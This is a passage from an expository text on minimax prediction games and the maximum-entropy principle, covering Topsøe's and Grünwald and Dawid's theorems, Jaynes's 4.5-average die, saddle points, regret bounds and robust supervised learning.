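Which distribution is hardest to predict depends on the loss. A die that shows only 1 or 6, each half the time, has a variance of 6.25, more than twice that of a fair die, but its Shannon entropy is only 0.69 nats because it has just two possible outcomes.

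### From Jaynes's principle to a game

Maximizing entropy is older than this use of it. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, Jaynes (1957) proposed that someone who knows only a few facts about a distribution should adopt the one with the largest Shannon entropy among those that fit the facts. Jaynes called this distribution "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information" and used it to derive the standard rules of statistical mechanics, where the known fact is the average energy. The proposal became popular, but its rationale remained in dispute. It doesn't involve a loss function, so it is not obvious why Shannon entropy should suit every purpose.

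*Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques* (Topsøe, 1979) describes a game in which an observer chooses a code, which assigns a codeword length to every possible outcome, and nature chooses a distribution from a set. The observer's loss is the average codeword length. Shorter codewords for some outcomes force longer ones for others, and if lengths need not be whole numbers, a code with lengths κ(x) amounts to a forecast q(x) = e^(−κ(x)). The average length is then the expected logarithmic loss, so if nature moves first, its best choice is Jaynes's distribution.

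Topsøe proved that the order of moves doesn't matter. When some P* in the convex set Γ attains the maximum entropy, the argument is short. Take any other P in Γ and let P_ε be the mixture with weight 1 − ε on P* and ε on P. The entropy of a mixture equals the average entropy of its parts plus their average divergence from the mixture. Leaving out one term that can't be negative,

H(P*) ≥ H(P_ε) ≥ (1 − ε)H(P*) + εH(P) + ε KL(P, P_ε)

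Rearranging gives H(P) + KL(P, P_ε) ≤ H(P*). The divergence is lower semicontinuous, so letting ε go to zero gives

H(P) + KL(P, P*) ≤ H(P*)

The left-hand side is the risk of the forecast p* when the data follow P. This risk is therefore at most H(P*) for every P in Γ, so the upper value cannot exceed the lower.

Topsøe's theorem covers any convex set of distributions on countably many outcomes whose entropies have a finite upper bound. The set need not be closed or contain a distribution of maximum entropy. Even then, distributions in the set whose entropies approach the supremum converge to a single limit, which may lie outside the set or have a smaller entropy than the supremum. This limit is the unique robust forecast. Any other forecast q has a worst-case risk higher by at least the divergence from the limit to q.

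Grünwald and Dawid extended the result to other losses. They find the P* in Γ with the largest generalised entropy H and use its Bayes predictor f*. R(P, f*) is linear in P, never falls below H and touches H at P*. If H is smooth at P*, the line is a tangent. It cannot slope upwards from P* towards any other member of Γ, because H has its maximum over Γ at P*. So R(P, f*) ≤ H(P*) throughout Γ, and (P*, f*) is a saddle point. If H has a corner at P*, many lines touch it there and some slope upwards, so the method needs more care.

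### Existence theorems for general losses

Grünwald and Dawid prove several theorems about when the two values agree and which optima exist. In all of these theorems, the learner may randomise and Γ is convex.

| Theorem | Further conditions on Γ | Conditions on the loss | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Finitely many outcomes, Γ closed | Bounded | Equal values, least favourable distribution |
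| 5.2 | Finitely many outcomes | Bounded, with a closed set of loss vectors | Robust predictor, saddle point once Γ includes its limits |
| 6.1 | Weakly closed and tight | Bounded above, upper semicontinuous in the outcome | Equal values, least favourable distribution |
| 6.3 | Finite entropies, maximum attained | Bayes predictors behave well in the limit | Saddle point |
| 6.4 | Finite entropies with a finite supremum, tight | Bayes predictors behave well in the limit | Equal values, robust predictor |

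Theorem 5.1 is close to von Neumann's theorem, but it doesn't guarantee that a robust predictor exists. Theorem 5.2 does, provided the set of loss vectors is closed. A predictor's loss vector lists its loss for each of the N outcomes, and the set includes the vectors of randomised predictors. The set is always closed for a finite list of predictors. It isn't closed in the earlier game with a = 0.5 forbidden, because (0.25, 0.25) is a limit of available vectors but no permitted prediction or mixture of predictions has that vector.

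Theorem 6.1 allows infinitely many outcomes, so tightness matters. Γ is tight if, for every ε > 0, a single compact set of outcomes has probability above 1 − ε under every member of Γ. The distributions on the line with mean 0 and variance 1 form a tight set, because by Chebyshev's inequality none of them puts more than 1/k² of its probability further than k from zero. The distributions that each put all their probability on a single positive integer do not form a tight set, because no bounded set contains most of the probability for all of them.

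The earlier game in which the larger integer wins shows what can go wrong without tightness. Let Γ contain every distribution on the positive integers, let the learner name an integer a, and let the loss be 1 if the outcome is at least a and 0 otherwise. This Γ is convex and weakly closed, and the loss is bounded and continuous, but Γ is not tight. The upper value is 1 and the lower value is 0. By a theorem of Yuri Prohorov, a tight and weakly closed set of distributions is weakly compact. Given the conditions on the loss, the risk is then upper semicontinuous on a compact set, and a minimax theorem such as Fan's finishes the proof.

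Theorem 6.1 leaves out logarithmic loss because that loss has no upper bound. With finitely many outcomes, one can get around this by excluding forecasts that give some outcome probability zero. This does not work with infinitely many outcomes, because the probabilities in a forecast sum to 1 and so must come arbitrarily close to zero, which makes every forecast's loss unbounded.

Theorems 6.3 and 6.4 therefore replace the bound with a condition on the Bayes predictors. Suppose Q₁, Q₂, … in Γ converge weakly to Q, and their entropies don't fall towards −∞. Then Q must have a Bayes predictor whose risk, under every P in Γ, is at most the lower limit of the risks of the Bayes predictors for Q₁, Q₂, …. For logarithmic loss, the Bayes predictor for Qₙ is Qₙ itself, and the condition follows from the lower semicontinuity of the divergence. Grünwald and Dawid verify it for countably many outcomes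 and for densities relative to a fixed probability measure.

The two theorems for infinitely many outcomes that rely on tightness each guarantee only half of a saddle point. Theorem 6.1 guarantees a least favourable distribution, and Theorem 6.4 guarantees a robust predictor.

### When the mean is known

Often the learner knows only the expected value τ of some quantity t(X), so Γ contains every distribution P with E_P[t(X)] = τ. For logarithmic loss, one can find the saddle point directly.

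1. Look for a forecast whose loss is a linear function of t: −log p*(x) = β₀ + βt(x). This is the same as p*(x) = exp(−β₀ − βt(x)), so the forecast belongs to an exponential family. Choose β₀ to make the probabilities sum to 1 and β to make the mean of t equal to τ, so that P* belongs to Γ.
2. Under any P in Γ, the risk of p* is β₀ + βE_P[t(X)] = β₀ + βτ. It is the same for the whole of Γ. Grünwald and Dawid call a predictor with this property an equaliser rule, and Topsøe calls the corresponding code cost-stable.
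3. P* is itself in Γ, and p* is the Bayes predictor for it, so this constant is H(P*).
4. For any P in Γ, H(P) is at most the risk of p* under P, which is H(P*). So P* has the largest entropy.
5. Any other forecast q has a risk above H(P*) under P*, and therefore a larger worst-case risk than p*. So p* is robust, and (P*, p*) is a saddle point.

*Why maximize entropy?* gives a version of the second step in which a player's payoff is the logarithm of the ratio between the chosen probability and a prior probability. The expected payoff is again the same whatever distribution the opponent picks.

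The five steps don't assume compactness or closedness, so they work in cases that the existence theorems don't cover. Let Γ be the set of distributions on the real line with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the learner announces a density. The standard normal density has logarithmic loss ½log(2π) + x²/2, whose expectation is about 1.42 for every distribution in Γ, including a fair coin that lands on −1 or +1. The saddle point exists even though Γ isn't weakly closed, the loss has no upper bound, and the entropy of the coin is −∞.

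In this example, halving the normal density at the points −1 and +1 changes no probabilities, because single points have probability zero under a density. The altered function is therefore still a best response to the normal distribution, but its loss against the coin is higher by log 2.

On an infinite set of outcomes, the first step can fail because no member of the exponential family has the required mean. Topsøe assigns each outcome a number, called its energy, and describes energies that grow so slowly that the mean energy within the family cannot exceed a finite critical value. If the required mean is higher, nature can reach it by placing very small probabilities on very high-energy outcomes, and the entropies approach a supremum that no distribution attains. The minimax and maximin values are still equal, and the robust forecast is the member of the family whose mean is the critical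 value. That mean is below the required one, so the forecast lies outside Γ.

### A die that averages 4.5

In 1962 lectures at Brandeis University, Jaynes asked what probabilities to assign to the next toss of a die that had averaged 4.5 spots over very many tosses. A fair die averages 3.5. If we take 4.5 as the exact expected value, Γ contains every distribution on the faces 1 to 6 with mean 4.5, and the solution is p(x) = e^(λx)/Z, where Z is the sum of e^(λx) over the six faces. The mean increases with λ, so a numerical search finds the one value that gives 4.5. Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* reports λ ≈ 0.371 and the probabilities in the second column below.

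| Face | Probability, logarithmic loss | Logarithmic loss if this face comes up | Probability, Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 2.91 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 2.54 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 2.17 | 0.138 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 1.80 | 0.195 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 1.43 | 0.252 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 1.06 | 0.310 |

The logarithmic loss falls by 0.371 with each extra spot, so its expectation depends only on the mean. Since log Z ≈ 3.283, the entropy is 3.283 − 4.5 × 0.371 ≈ 1.61 nats. A die that shows only 4 and 5, equally often, has expected loss (1.80 + 1.43)/2 ≈ 1.61, and a die that shows 1 with probability 0.3 and 6 with probability 0.7 has expected loss 0.3 × 2.91 + 0.7 × 1.06 ≈ 1.61.

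A forecast can be an equaliser without being robust. The uniform forecast, 1/6 for each face, loses log 6 ≈ 1.79 under every distribution in Γ, so it is an equaliser too, but a worse one. It is the Bayes predictor only for the fair die, which isn't in Γ.

The guarantee of 1.61 depends on the mean being right. If the true mean is 4.4, the forecast loses 0.037 nats more, and if it is 4.6, the forecast loses 0.037 nats less. The rate at which the loss changes with the true mean is the coefficient β of the exponential family, which is also the rate at which the maximum entropy changes with the required mean.

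van Enk (2014), in *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics*, reviews a more basic objection. Jaynes's data are an average of past tosses, and turning them into an exact constraint on the probabilities is a choice. A Bayesian would start with a prior over the die's six unknown chances and update it. With a uniform prior and very many tosses, van Enk obtains 0.062, 0.078, 0.103, 0.153, 0.262 and 0.342. The numbers are close to Jaynes's, but the difference is one of principle, and it shows more clearly when the average is 3.5. There the maximum-entropy answer is uniform, while the Bayesian gives faces 3 and 4 a probability of 0.193 each and faces 1 and 6 only 0.141.

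Grünwald and Dawid acknowledge that this conflict with Bayesian updating carries over to their general theory. The conflict matters less for a robust learner than it did for Jaynes, since the learner needs a forecast that does well on all of Γ and doesn't have to believe in P*. Van Enk's Bayesian forecast has a worst-case expected loss of about 1.68 nats over the same Γ, so using it instead of P* adds at most 0.07 nats of expected loss here.

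### Other losses with a known mean

The same steps work for any loss if some predictor has a loss of the form β₀ + βt(x) and is the Bayes predictor for some distribution in Γ. Grünwald and Dawid show that this predictor is then an equaliser and forms a saddle point with that distribution. As τ varies, the maximum-entropy distributions form a family, which they call a generalised exponential family. Each loss has its own family, which is an ordinary exponential family only for the logarithmic loss.

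For Brier loss the family consists of straight lines, because the loss 1 − 2p(x) + Σp(y)² is linear in x exactly when p is. *Introduction to Logical Entropy and its Relationship to Shannon Entropy* (2021), which calls 1 − Σp(x)² logical entropy, gives the formula for the last column of the table. It also points out that this solution is the distribution in Γ closest to uniform in Euclidean distance, which is another reason to consider it the least committed choice.

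A learner's worst-case loss depends on which column's forecast it uses. The straight-line forecast has a worst-case Brier loss of 0.776 over Γ, against 0.823 for Jaynes's forecast. Under logarithmic loss, the straight-line forecast has a worst case of 1.94 nats, against 1.61 for Jaynes's forecast and 1.79 for the uniform forecast, because it gives face 1 a probability of only 0.024. The game therefore supports maximising Shannon entropy for a learner who faces logarithmic loss and accepts the worst-case criterion, but not as a neutral way to fill in missing information.

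Unlike exponentials, straight lines can also drop below zero. If the die averages 5, the Brier formula gives face 1 a negative probability. The correct solution, which *Introduction to Logical Entropy and its Relationship to Shannon Entropy* reports, is 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for faces 1 to 6. Its loss is linear in x on faces 2 to 6 but lower than the line at face 1, so the forecast is robust without being an equaliser. Its risk is 0.70 under the members of Γ that give face 1 no probability and lower under all the others. For example, the risk is 0.66 if the die shows 1 with probability 0.2 and 6 with probability 0.8. Grünwald and Dawid prove that, when a saddle point exists and τ is not at the edge of its possible range, the loss must be linear in t(x) on the outcomes to which P* gives positive probability, but not necessarily elsewhere.

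### From probabilities to matrices

Wu and Farnia (2026), in *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle*, extend the game to density matrices. These are symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues are non-negative and sum to 1, and so form a probability distribution. The Shannon entropy of that distribution is the von Neumann entropy S(ρ) = −Tr(ρ log ρ), where Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Physicists use density matrices to describe quantum states. In machine learning, they come from dividing a table of pairwise similarities between n items by n. The entropy then ranges from 0, when all the items are identical, to log n, when no two are at all similar.

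Nature now picks a matrix ρ from a convex, compact set Γ, the learner picks a matrix σ, and the loss is −Tr(ρ log σ), which is linear in ρ and convex in σ. The loss equals the von Neumann entropy S(ρ) plus a divergence that is zero only when σ = ρ. The learner's best response to ρ is therefore σ = ρ, the generalised entropy is S(ρ), and the lower value is the maximum of S(ρ) over Γ. Wu and Farnia prove that a saddle point exists by applying Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to the two players' best responses. They keep all eigenvalues above a small ε because a zero eigenvalue, like a zero probability in a forecast, can make the loss infinite.

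Linear constraints on ρ correspond to known means. Suppose Γ fixes the values of Tr(ρA_j) for some matrices A_j and contains a matrix ρ* with no zero eigenvalues. If log ρ* is a weighted sum of the A_j and the identity, then ρ* has the same loss against every member of Γ. The five steps for a known mean then apply with traces in place of expectations.

Wu and Farnia use the principle to combine four pretrained image models. Each model gives a similarity matrix for the same images, and they weight the matrices so that the mixture has the largest von Neumann entropy. A linear classifier on the combined features reached 85.1% accuracy on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, against 81.8% for the best single model, and the combination also beat the single models on the three other data sets. This is weak evidence for the entropy criterion, because the combination has the features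 of all four models and was compared only with single models. An equally weighted combination might have done as well. The minimax guarantee also applies to the loss −Tr(ρ log σ), not to classification accuracy.

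## When does the worst distribution tell us the best predictor?

One way to look for a robust predictor is to find the least favourable distribution P* and use its Bayes predictor, since fitting a predictor to one known distribution is ordinary statistics. This method worked for the die with a known mean and for the coin with squared error. With other losses it can fail badly, even when the upper and lower values are equal.

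### What a saddle point guarantees

Theorem 4.1 of Grünwald and Dawid starts from a saddle point (P*, f*) whose risk V = R(P*, f*) is finite. By the definition of a saddle point,

R(P, f*) ≤ V ≤ R(P*, f) for every P in Γ and every f

The rest follows in three steps.

1. Under P*, no predictor has a risk below V, and f* has a risk of exactly V. So f* is a Bayes predictor for P*, and H(P*) = V.
2. Take any other P in Γ. H(P) is the smallest risk achievable under P, so H(P) ≤ R(P, f*) ≤ V = H(P*). So P* has the largest generalised entropy in Γ.
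3. The worst-case risk of any predictor f is at least R(P*, f), which is at least V. The worst-case risk of f* is V, so f* is robust.

The proof doesn't use convexity, compactness or continuity. Those conditions matter only for showing that a saddle point exists. Shafiee and colleagues note that the result is attractive because the robust predictor solves a classical learning problem, with the least favourable distribution in place of the unknown true one.

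The theorem assumes that we already have f*, but in the recipe we start from P* and have to find f*. We therefore need to know which Bayes predictors for P* are robust. When the two values are equal, any robust predictor forms a saddle point with any least favourable distribution. So every robust predictor is a Bayes predictor for every least favourable distribution, but a least favourable distribution can also have Bayes predictors that are not robust.

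### Guessing a coin

In the coin-guessing game with 0–1 loss, where p may be anything from 0 to 1, P* is the fair coin and the robust predictor is the fair random guess. Every guess, random or not, is wrong half the time against a fair coin, so every guess is a Bayes predictor for P*. But a learner who guesses 1 with probability 0.7 has a worst-case risk of 0.7. Knowing P* therefore does not help us find the robust guess.

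If the learner knows that p lies between 0.6 and 0.9, the recipe works. The entropy is now 1 − p, which is largest at p = 0.6. The only Bayes predictor for that coin always guesses 1. Its risk is 1 − p, which is at most 0.4 for every possible p, so it is robust.

In an example from Grünwald and Dawid, the recipe narrows the choice of predictor but doesn't settle it. The outcome is −1, 0 or 1, the learner knows its mean, and the loss is again 0–1. If the mean is 0.2, their formulas give P* the probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the Bayes predictors are 0, 1 and every random choice between the two. Always guessing 1 has a risk of 0.8 if the outcome is 0 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2. Always guessing 0 has a risk of 1 if the outcome is never 0. The robust predictor guesses 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. Its loss is 1, 2/3 and 1/3 on the three outcomes, which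 is linear in the outcome, so its risk is 0.6 under every distribution with mean 0.2. The learner can find it by searching the Bayes predictors for an equaliser.

### When there is only one Bayes predictor

If a saddle point exists and P* has only one Bayes predictor, that predictor must be the robust one. Grünwald and Dawid call a loss strict if every distribution in Γ has exactly one Bayes predictor. Their Corollary 4.1 has a weaker condition, which allows a distribution to have several Bayes predictors if they all have the same risk under every member of Γ. Squared error is strict when the prediction is a single number, and so are logarithmic and Brier loss when the learner announces probabilities for finitely many outcomes. Under logarithmic and Brier loss, the robust forecast is P* itself, so it belongs to Γ even though the learner could have announced a forecast outside Γ.

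Without a saddle point, a strict loss does not guarantee that the Bayes predictor for the least favourable distribution is robust. In the earlier game where p is either 0.2 or 0.9, squared error is strict, but the Bayes predictor for the least favourable p = 0.2 is not robust.

### When the entropy is smooth

Grünwald and Dawid's Theorem 6.2 gives conditions under which (P*, f*) is a saddle point. Γ must be convex, P* must attain a finite maximum of H over Γ, and f* must be a Bayes predictor for P*. For every other P in Γ, the line from P to P* must also extend a little beyond P* through points that are still probability distributions, though they may lie outside Γ, and H must be differentiable at P* along this line.

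The proof applies the earlier tangent argument along each of these lines. If, for every P, the points on the line just beyond P* also belong to Γ, then the tangents must be flat and f* is an equaliser. For the coin with 0–1 loss, H has a corner at p = 1/2 but is smooth at p = 0.6.

If there are finitely many outcomes and P* gives all of them positive probability, a corner in H at P* means that predictors with different risks are all optimal at P*. Smoothness of H at P* is then nearly equivalent to uniqueness of the optimal predictor.

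Grünwald and Dawid give another argument, without derivatives, that shows what uniqueness contributes. Let f_λ be the Bayes predictor for the mixture (1 − λ)P* + λP, where P is in Γ and λ is small. The mixture belongs to Γ, so the risk of f_λ under it is at most H(P*). The risk of f_λ under P* is at least H(P*). Since its risk under the mixture is a weighted average of its risks under P and P*, the risk under P can't exceed the risk under P*. As λ shrinks to zero, the risk under P* falls to H(P*), so in the limit the risk under P is at most H(P*).

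This protects the learner only against the P that went into the mixture. In the coin game with every p allowed, mixing a little of p = 0.9 into the fair coin makes 1 the best guess, while mixing in a little of p = 0.1 makes 0 the best guess. If P* has only one Bayes predictor, and risks behave well in the limit, then f_λ approaches that predictor whichever P the learner mixes in, so it is safe against every distribution in Γ.

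### Missing distributions and empty regions

We can't use the recipe if no distribution attains the lower value. Suppose the loss is squared error and 0.6 < p ≤ 0.9. The entropy p(1 − p) gets as close as we like to 0.24 without reaching it. The prediction a = 0.6 has a risk of 0.36 − 0.2p, which is below 0.24 for every allowed p, so it is robust and the two values are equal. But a = 0.6 is not a Bayes predictor for any distribution in Γ.

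When there are finitely many outcomes, Theorem 5.2 lets us solve this problem by adding the limits of Γ, here p = 0.6. A robust predictor can then be found among the Bayes predictors of the least favourable distribution in the larger set. Because risk is continuous in P, adding the limits doesn't change any predictor's worst-case risk, so a predictor that is robust for the larger set is also robust for Γ.

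| Possible values of p | Loss | Least favourable p | Its Bayes predictors | Robust predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0–1 | 0.5 | Every guess | Guess 1 half the time |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0–1 | 0.6 | Guess 1 | Guess 1 |
| 0.2 or 0.9 | Squared | 0.2 | a = 0.2 | a = 0.5 |
| 0.2 to 0.9 | Squared | 0.5 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.5 |
| Above 0.6, up to 0.9 | Squared | None | None | a = 0.6 |

A different problem appears when the learner sees features before predicting. Suppose there are two types of patient, and half of type A and 90% of type B have a disease. The learner knows this but not the share s of patients who will be type B. The predictor consists of two numbers, a for type A and b for type B, and the loss is squared error. The smallest achievable risk is 0.25(1 − s) + 0.09s, which is largest at s = 0, so P* contains only type A. A Bayes predictor for P* must have a = 0.5 but can have any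 b, because P* contains no type B patients.

Many of these Bayes predictors are poor. With b = 0, the risk is 0.9 if all patients are of type B. A robust predictor must keep the risk on type B at or below 0.25, so b must lie between 0.5 and 1. Squared error is strict in each prediction, but this doesn't make the predictor unique where P* has no probability. Theorem 6.2 doesn't apply either, because extending the line from any s > 0 past s = 0 would give negative shares. Mixing in a few patients of type B solves the problem here by making b = 0.9 the unique best choice.

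*Distributionally Robust Gaussian Process Regression and Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Zhang, Blanchet and colleagues, 2022) gives a richer case in which the recipe succeeds. Gaussian process regression estimates an unknown function from noisy measurements at a few points by treating the function as a random draw from a Gaussian model. In the paper's game, nature may replace this model with any distribution within a fixed Wasserstein distance of it, which limits how much probability nature can move and how far. The learner's loss is the squared error summed over the whole domain. The game's upper and lower values are equal whatever distance is allowed.

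When a saddle point exists in this game, P* is itself Gaussian and the robust predictor is its conditional mean, a linear function of the measurements. Zhang and colleagues' theorem on the saddle point also requires the matrix of second moments of the measurements under P* to be invertible. Otherwise P* would confine the measurements to a lower-dimensional set and leave the prediction undetermined outside it, as it did for patients of type B. They show that the matrix is always invertible if the radius is small enough.

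A learner can also start the recipe from the wrong distribution. Software for robust training often searches for a distribution that is worst for the current predictor. Even if that predictor is f*, the search may not return the least favourable distribution P*. For example, when p ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 and the loss is squared error, f* has a risk of 0.25 under every p, so every p is worst for it. But the Bayes predictor for p = 0.9 has a worst-case risk of 0.65. Shafiee and colleagues compared the two kinds of distribution in an image classification task. Images from a distribution that was only worst for the robust classifier could fool an algorithm but not a person, while images from the least favourable distribution could fool both.

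### How much the robust predictor can lose

A saddle point also limits the regret of f*, which is its risk under P minus the smallest risk achievable under P. Since R(P, f*) ≤ H(P*) for every P in Γ, subtracting H(P) from both sides gives

R(P, f*) − H(P) ≤ H(P*) − H(P)

The robust predictor is therefore nearly optimal when the true distribution is nearly as hard to predict as the worst one, but the bound allows a large regret when the true distribution is much easier to predict. For the die with a mean of 4.5 and logarithmic loss, H(P*) is 1.61 nats. If the die shows only 4 and 5, equally often, its entropy is 0.69 nats, and the robust forecast loses 0.92 nats more per toss than the best forecast for that die. The bound is exact here because the robust forecast is an equaliser. For the coin with p between 0.6 and 0.9 and 0–1 loss, the bound at p = 0.9 is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, but the actual regret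 is zero because the robust guess, 1, is also the best guess for that coin.

For Brier loss the bound has a geometric meaning. The regret of a forecast q under P is the squared distance between q and p. Let u be the uniform forecast, which has the same loss whatever happens. Rewriting each entropy in terms of the distance from u turns the bound into

‖p − p*‖² + ‖p* − u‖² ≤ ‖p − u‖²

This is Pythagoras' theorem with an inequality sign, which means that the triangle with corners p, p* and u has an angle of at least 90 degrees at p*. When Γ fixes a mean, it is a flat slice through the set of all distributions, and p* is the point of the slice nearest to u. If every outcome has positive probability under p*, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and f* is an equaliser. For the die with a mean of 5, p* lies on the edge of the slice because it gives face 1 probability zero. The angle is larger than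 90 degrees for every p that gives face 1 some probability.

Grünwald and Dawid prove a version of this Pythagorean inequality for any loss, with regret replacing squared distance and any predictor whose risk is the same for every distribution in Γ replacing u. If every distribution in Γ has finite entropy, the inequality holds for every P in Γ exactly when (P*, f*) is a saddle point. Setting P = P* in the inequality shows that f* has no regret under P*, so f* is a Bayes predictor for P*. For every other P in Γ, the inequality rearranges to R(P, f*) ≤ H(P*). Together, these two facts make (P*, f*) a saddle point.

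This result doesn't assume that Γ is convex, so it can settle cases that the existence theorems leave out. Suppose Γ is the surface of a sphere inside the set of all distributions, and the loss is Brier loss. If u lies outside the sphere, the angle at the nearest point is never less than 90 degrees, so the recipe works. If u lies inside, the angle is less than 90 degrees and the forecast with the largest entropy isn't robust.

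### What "optimal" does not mean

The robust predictor has the best guarantee, but it may not be the best predictor under the true distribution. If p may lie between 0.2 and 0.9 and is in fact 0.9, the robust prediction of 0.5 has a risk of 0.25, while a learner who knew p would have a risk of 0.09. The guarantee does not apply if the true distribution lies outside Γ.

A robust predictor can have a higher risk than necessary on some distributions in Γ. For the two types of patient, a = 0.5 with b = 0.5 is robust, and so is a = 0.5 with b = 0.9. The second predictor has the same risk when the share s of type B is zero and a lower risk for every larger share. The worst-case criterion ranks the two equally because it uses only their risk at s = 0. A learner should therefore choose among robust predictors by another standard, such as the average risk over Γ.

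### Objections to the worst-case criterion

Grünwald and Halpern (2014) answer the usual objection that the minimax criterion is too pessimistic. They note in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* that the minimax solution often coincides with the Bayes solution for a maximum-entropy distribution, which few people regard as a pessimistic choice. They illustrate this with the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it and offers the contestant the chance to switch. The textbook solution assumes that the host chooses at random when both of the other doors are empty. The minimax solution drops this assumption and still recommends switching, which wins with probability 2/3 however the host chooses.

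This reply is convincing only to the extent that P* is plausible. In Monty Hall, the worst case is an ordinary host. In the example with two types of patient, it is a hospital with no type B patients, which the learner may have good reason to rule out.

A related complaint is that learners rarely know the exact boundary of Γ, and P* often lies on it. With squared error, the robust prediction is 0.6 if p is known to be at least 0.6, and 0.55 if p is known to be at least 0.55. Grünwald and Halpern answer that sharp boundaries are natural in some problems, including Monty Hall. That answer doesn't help someone who chose the limit of 0.6 by rough judgement.

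The conflict with Bayesian updating is harder to dismiss. In Grünwald and Halpern's example, the learner predicts a binary variable Y under 0–1 loss and knows that Y = 1 has probability 2/3. Before predicting, the learner sees another binary variable X, which may depend on Y in any way. Γ includes distributions in which X is independent of Y, and these are least favourable. The robust rule ignores X and always predicts 1, with a risk of 1/3.

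The learner could instead wait until X is known, condition every distribution in Γ on its value and then apply the worst-case criterion. Given that value, the distributions in Γ assign Y = 1 every probability from 0 to 1, so the learner's best choice is a fair random guess, with a risk of 1/2. Statisticians call this widening of the possible probabilities dilation. It happens whichever value X takes, so the learner knows before looking that the observation will lead to a worse decision. This can't happen when Γ contains only one distribution.

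Grünwald and Halpern reply that the two answers come from different games. In one, an opponent picks the distribution before X is known, and the best strategy is to ignore X. In the other, the opponent picks it after seeing X, and the best strategy is to condition on X and then guess at random. Each rule is the learner's part of a saddle point in its own game, and a learner who keeps to one game has no reason to switch rules halfway.

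This removes the contradiction, but the learner still has to decide which game fits the problem. When someone trains a predictor once and then applies it to a fixed population, the distribution doesn't react to each new value of X, so the game in which nature moves first is the better description. The choice doesn't matter if nature can set the distribution of X and, for each value of X, the distribution of Y separately, because conditioning then gives a rule that is robust in both games. In the example, nature can't set these distributions separately because the overall probability of Y = 1 must be 2/3.

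Changing the mathematical framework doesn't eliminate dilation. In *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities*, Wheeler (2021) defends the theory of lower previsions, which is built on avoiding commitments that guarantee a loss, and argues that it is free of the other known anomalies of updating but not of dilation.

*Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues) contrasts the worst-case rule with two other decision rules for sets of distributions. E-admissibility allows any predictor that is a Bayes predictor for at least one distribution in Γ. Maximality rejects a predictor only if a single alternative is better under every distribution in Γ. By Theorem 4.1, the robust predictor at a saddle point is E-admissible, since it is a Bayes predictor for P*.

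Without a saddle point, the robust predictor may not be best under any distribution in the set. If p is either 0.2 or 0.9 and the loss is squared error, the robust prediction is 0.5, which is best under neither value of p. E-admissibility therefore rejects 0.5 and allows only 0.2 and 0.9, while maximality allows everything from 0.2 to 0.9. Both rules leave several predictors to choose from, and neither excludes the inferior b = 0.5 for patients of type B, because it ties with b = 0.9 when there are no such patients.

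## How does this work when a label is predicted from features?

A learner usually sees some features X, such as a patient's test results, before predicting a label Y, such as a diagnosis. A predictor f is then a rule that gives a prediction f(x) for every input x, and nature chooses a joint distribution of X and Y. If X has finitely many possible values, the risk is the sum over x of

P(x) E[ℓ(f(x), Y) | X = x]

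The expected loss is still linear in P, so the earlier theorems apply with the pair (X, Y) as the outcome. A learner who may use any rule can pick the best prediction for each x separately, so the smallest achievable risk is the entropy of Y given x, averaged over x. This is the conditional entropy H(Y|X). For logarithmic loss it is Shannon's conditional entropy, for squared error it is the average variance of Y given X, and for 0–1 loss it is the probability that the best guess is wrong. The lower value of the game is the largest conditional entropy of any distribution in Γ.

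### Why many authors fix the distribution of the features

Searching over all joint distributions is rarely practical. In *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, Farnia and Tse (2016) give the example of predicting a trait from 3,000,000 genetic markers with three variants each, which makes 3^3,000,000 possible inputs. They and many others therefore restrict Γ to distributions in which X follows its empirical distribution, so each of the n training inputs has probability 1/n. Nature can then change only the conditional distribution of Y given X, and its problem splits into one small problem per training input, with a few shared constraints.

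Fixing the distribution of X also means that every type of patient in the training data keeps its weight, so nature can no longer remove a type altogether, as it did with type B earlier.

### An example with two labels

Suppose X and Y are each −1 or 1, X takes each value with probability 0.5, and the learner knows that E[XY] = 0.6. The product XY is 1 if Y = X and −1 otherwise, so Y = X with probability 0.8. Let a be the probability that Y = 1 when X = 1, and b the probability that Y = 1 when X = −1. The constraint means that a − b = 0.6, so b can be anything from 0 to 0.4. One distribution in Γ has a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. Another has a = 1 and b = 0.4, so the guess Y = X is wrong only when X = −1.

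Under logarithmic loss, the rule that gives probability 0.8 to Y = X loses −log 0.8 ≈ 0.223 nats when Y = X and −log 0.2 ≈ 1.609 nats otherwise. Its expected loss is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 ≈ 0.500 nats under every distribution in Γ, so it is an equaliser. It is also the Bayes rule for the distribution in Γ with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. The rule and this distribution form a saddle point, by the same argument as for a known mean without features.

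The rule can be written as

probability of Y = 1 given x = 1/(1 + e^(−1.386x))

This is logistic regression, in which the logarithm of the odds is a linear function of the features. Here it is 1.386x, because odds of 0.8 to 0.2 are 4 and log 4 ≈ 1.386. When a = 1 and b = 0.4, a learner who knew the distribution would lose only 0.337 nats, so the robust rule's regret is about 0.16 nats.

### From the ambiguity set to a regression

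Farnia and Tse treat the general case. A function θ turns the label into one or more numbers θ_i(Y). For regression θ(Y) is Y itself, and for classification it is a list of indicators, one for each class except the last. Their Γ contains every joint distribution in which

- X has its empirical distribution;
- for each i, the vector E[θ_i(Y)X] lies within a distance ε_i of its average in the training data.

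Their first theorem extends Grünwald and Dawid's results for finitely many outcomes to rules that predict a label from features. Under similar conditions on Γ and the loss, a robust rule exists and is a Bayes rule for a distribution that maximises H(Y|X). If the Bayes rules also vary continuously with the distribution, every Bayes rule for that distribution is robust. Logarithmic and squared loss meet this continuity condition, but 0–1 loss doesn't, for the same reason as in the coin game.

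The second theorem makes the problem computable.

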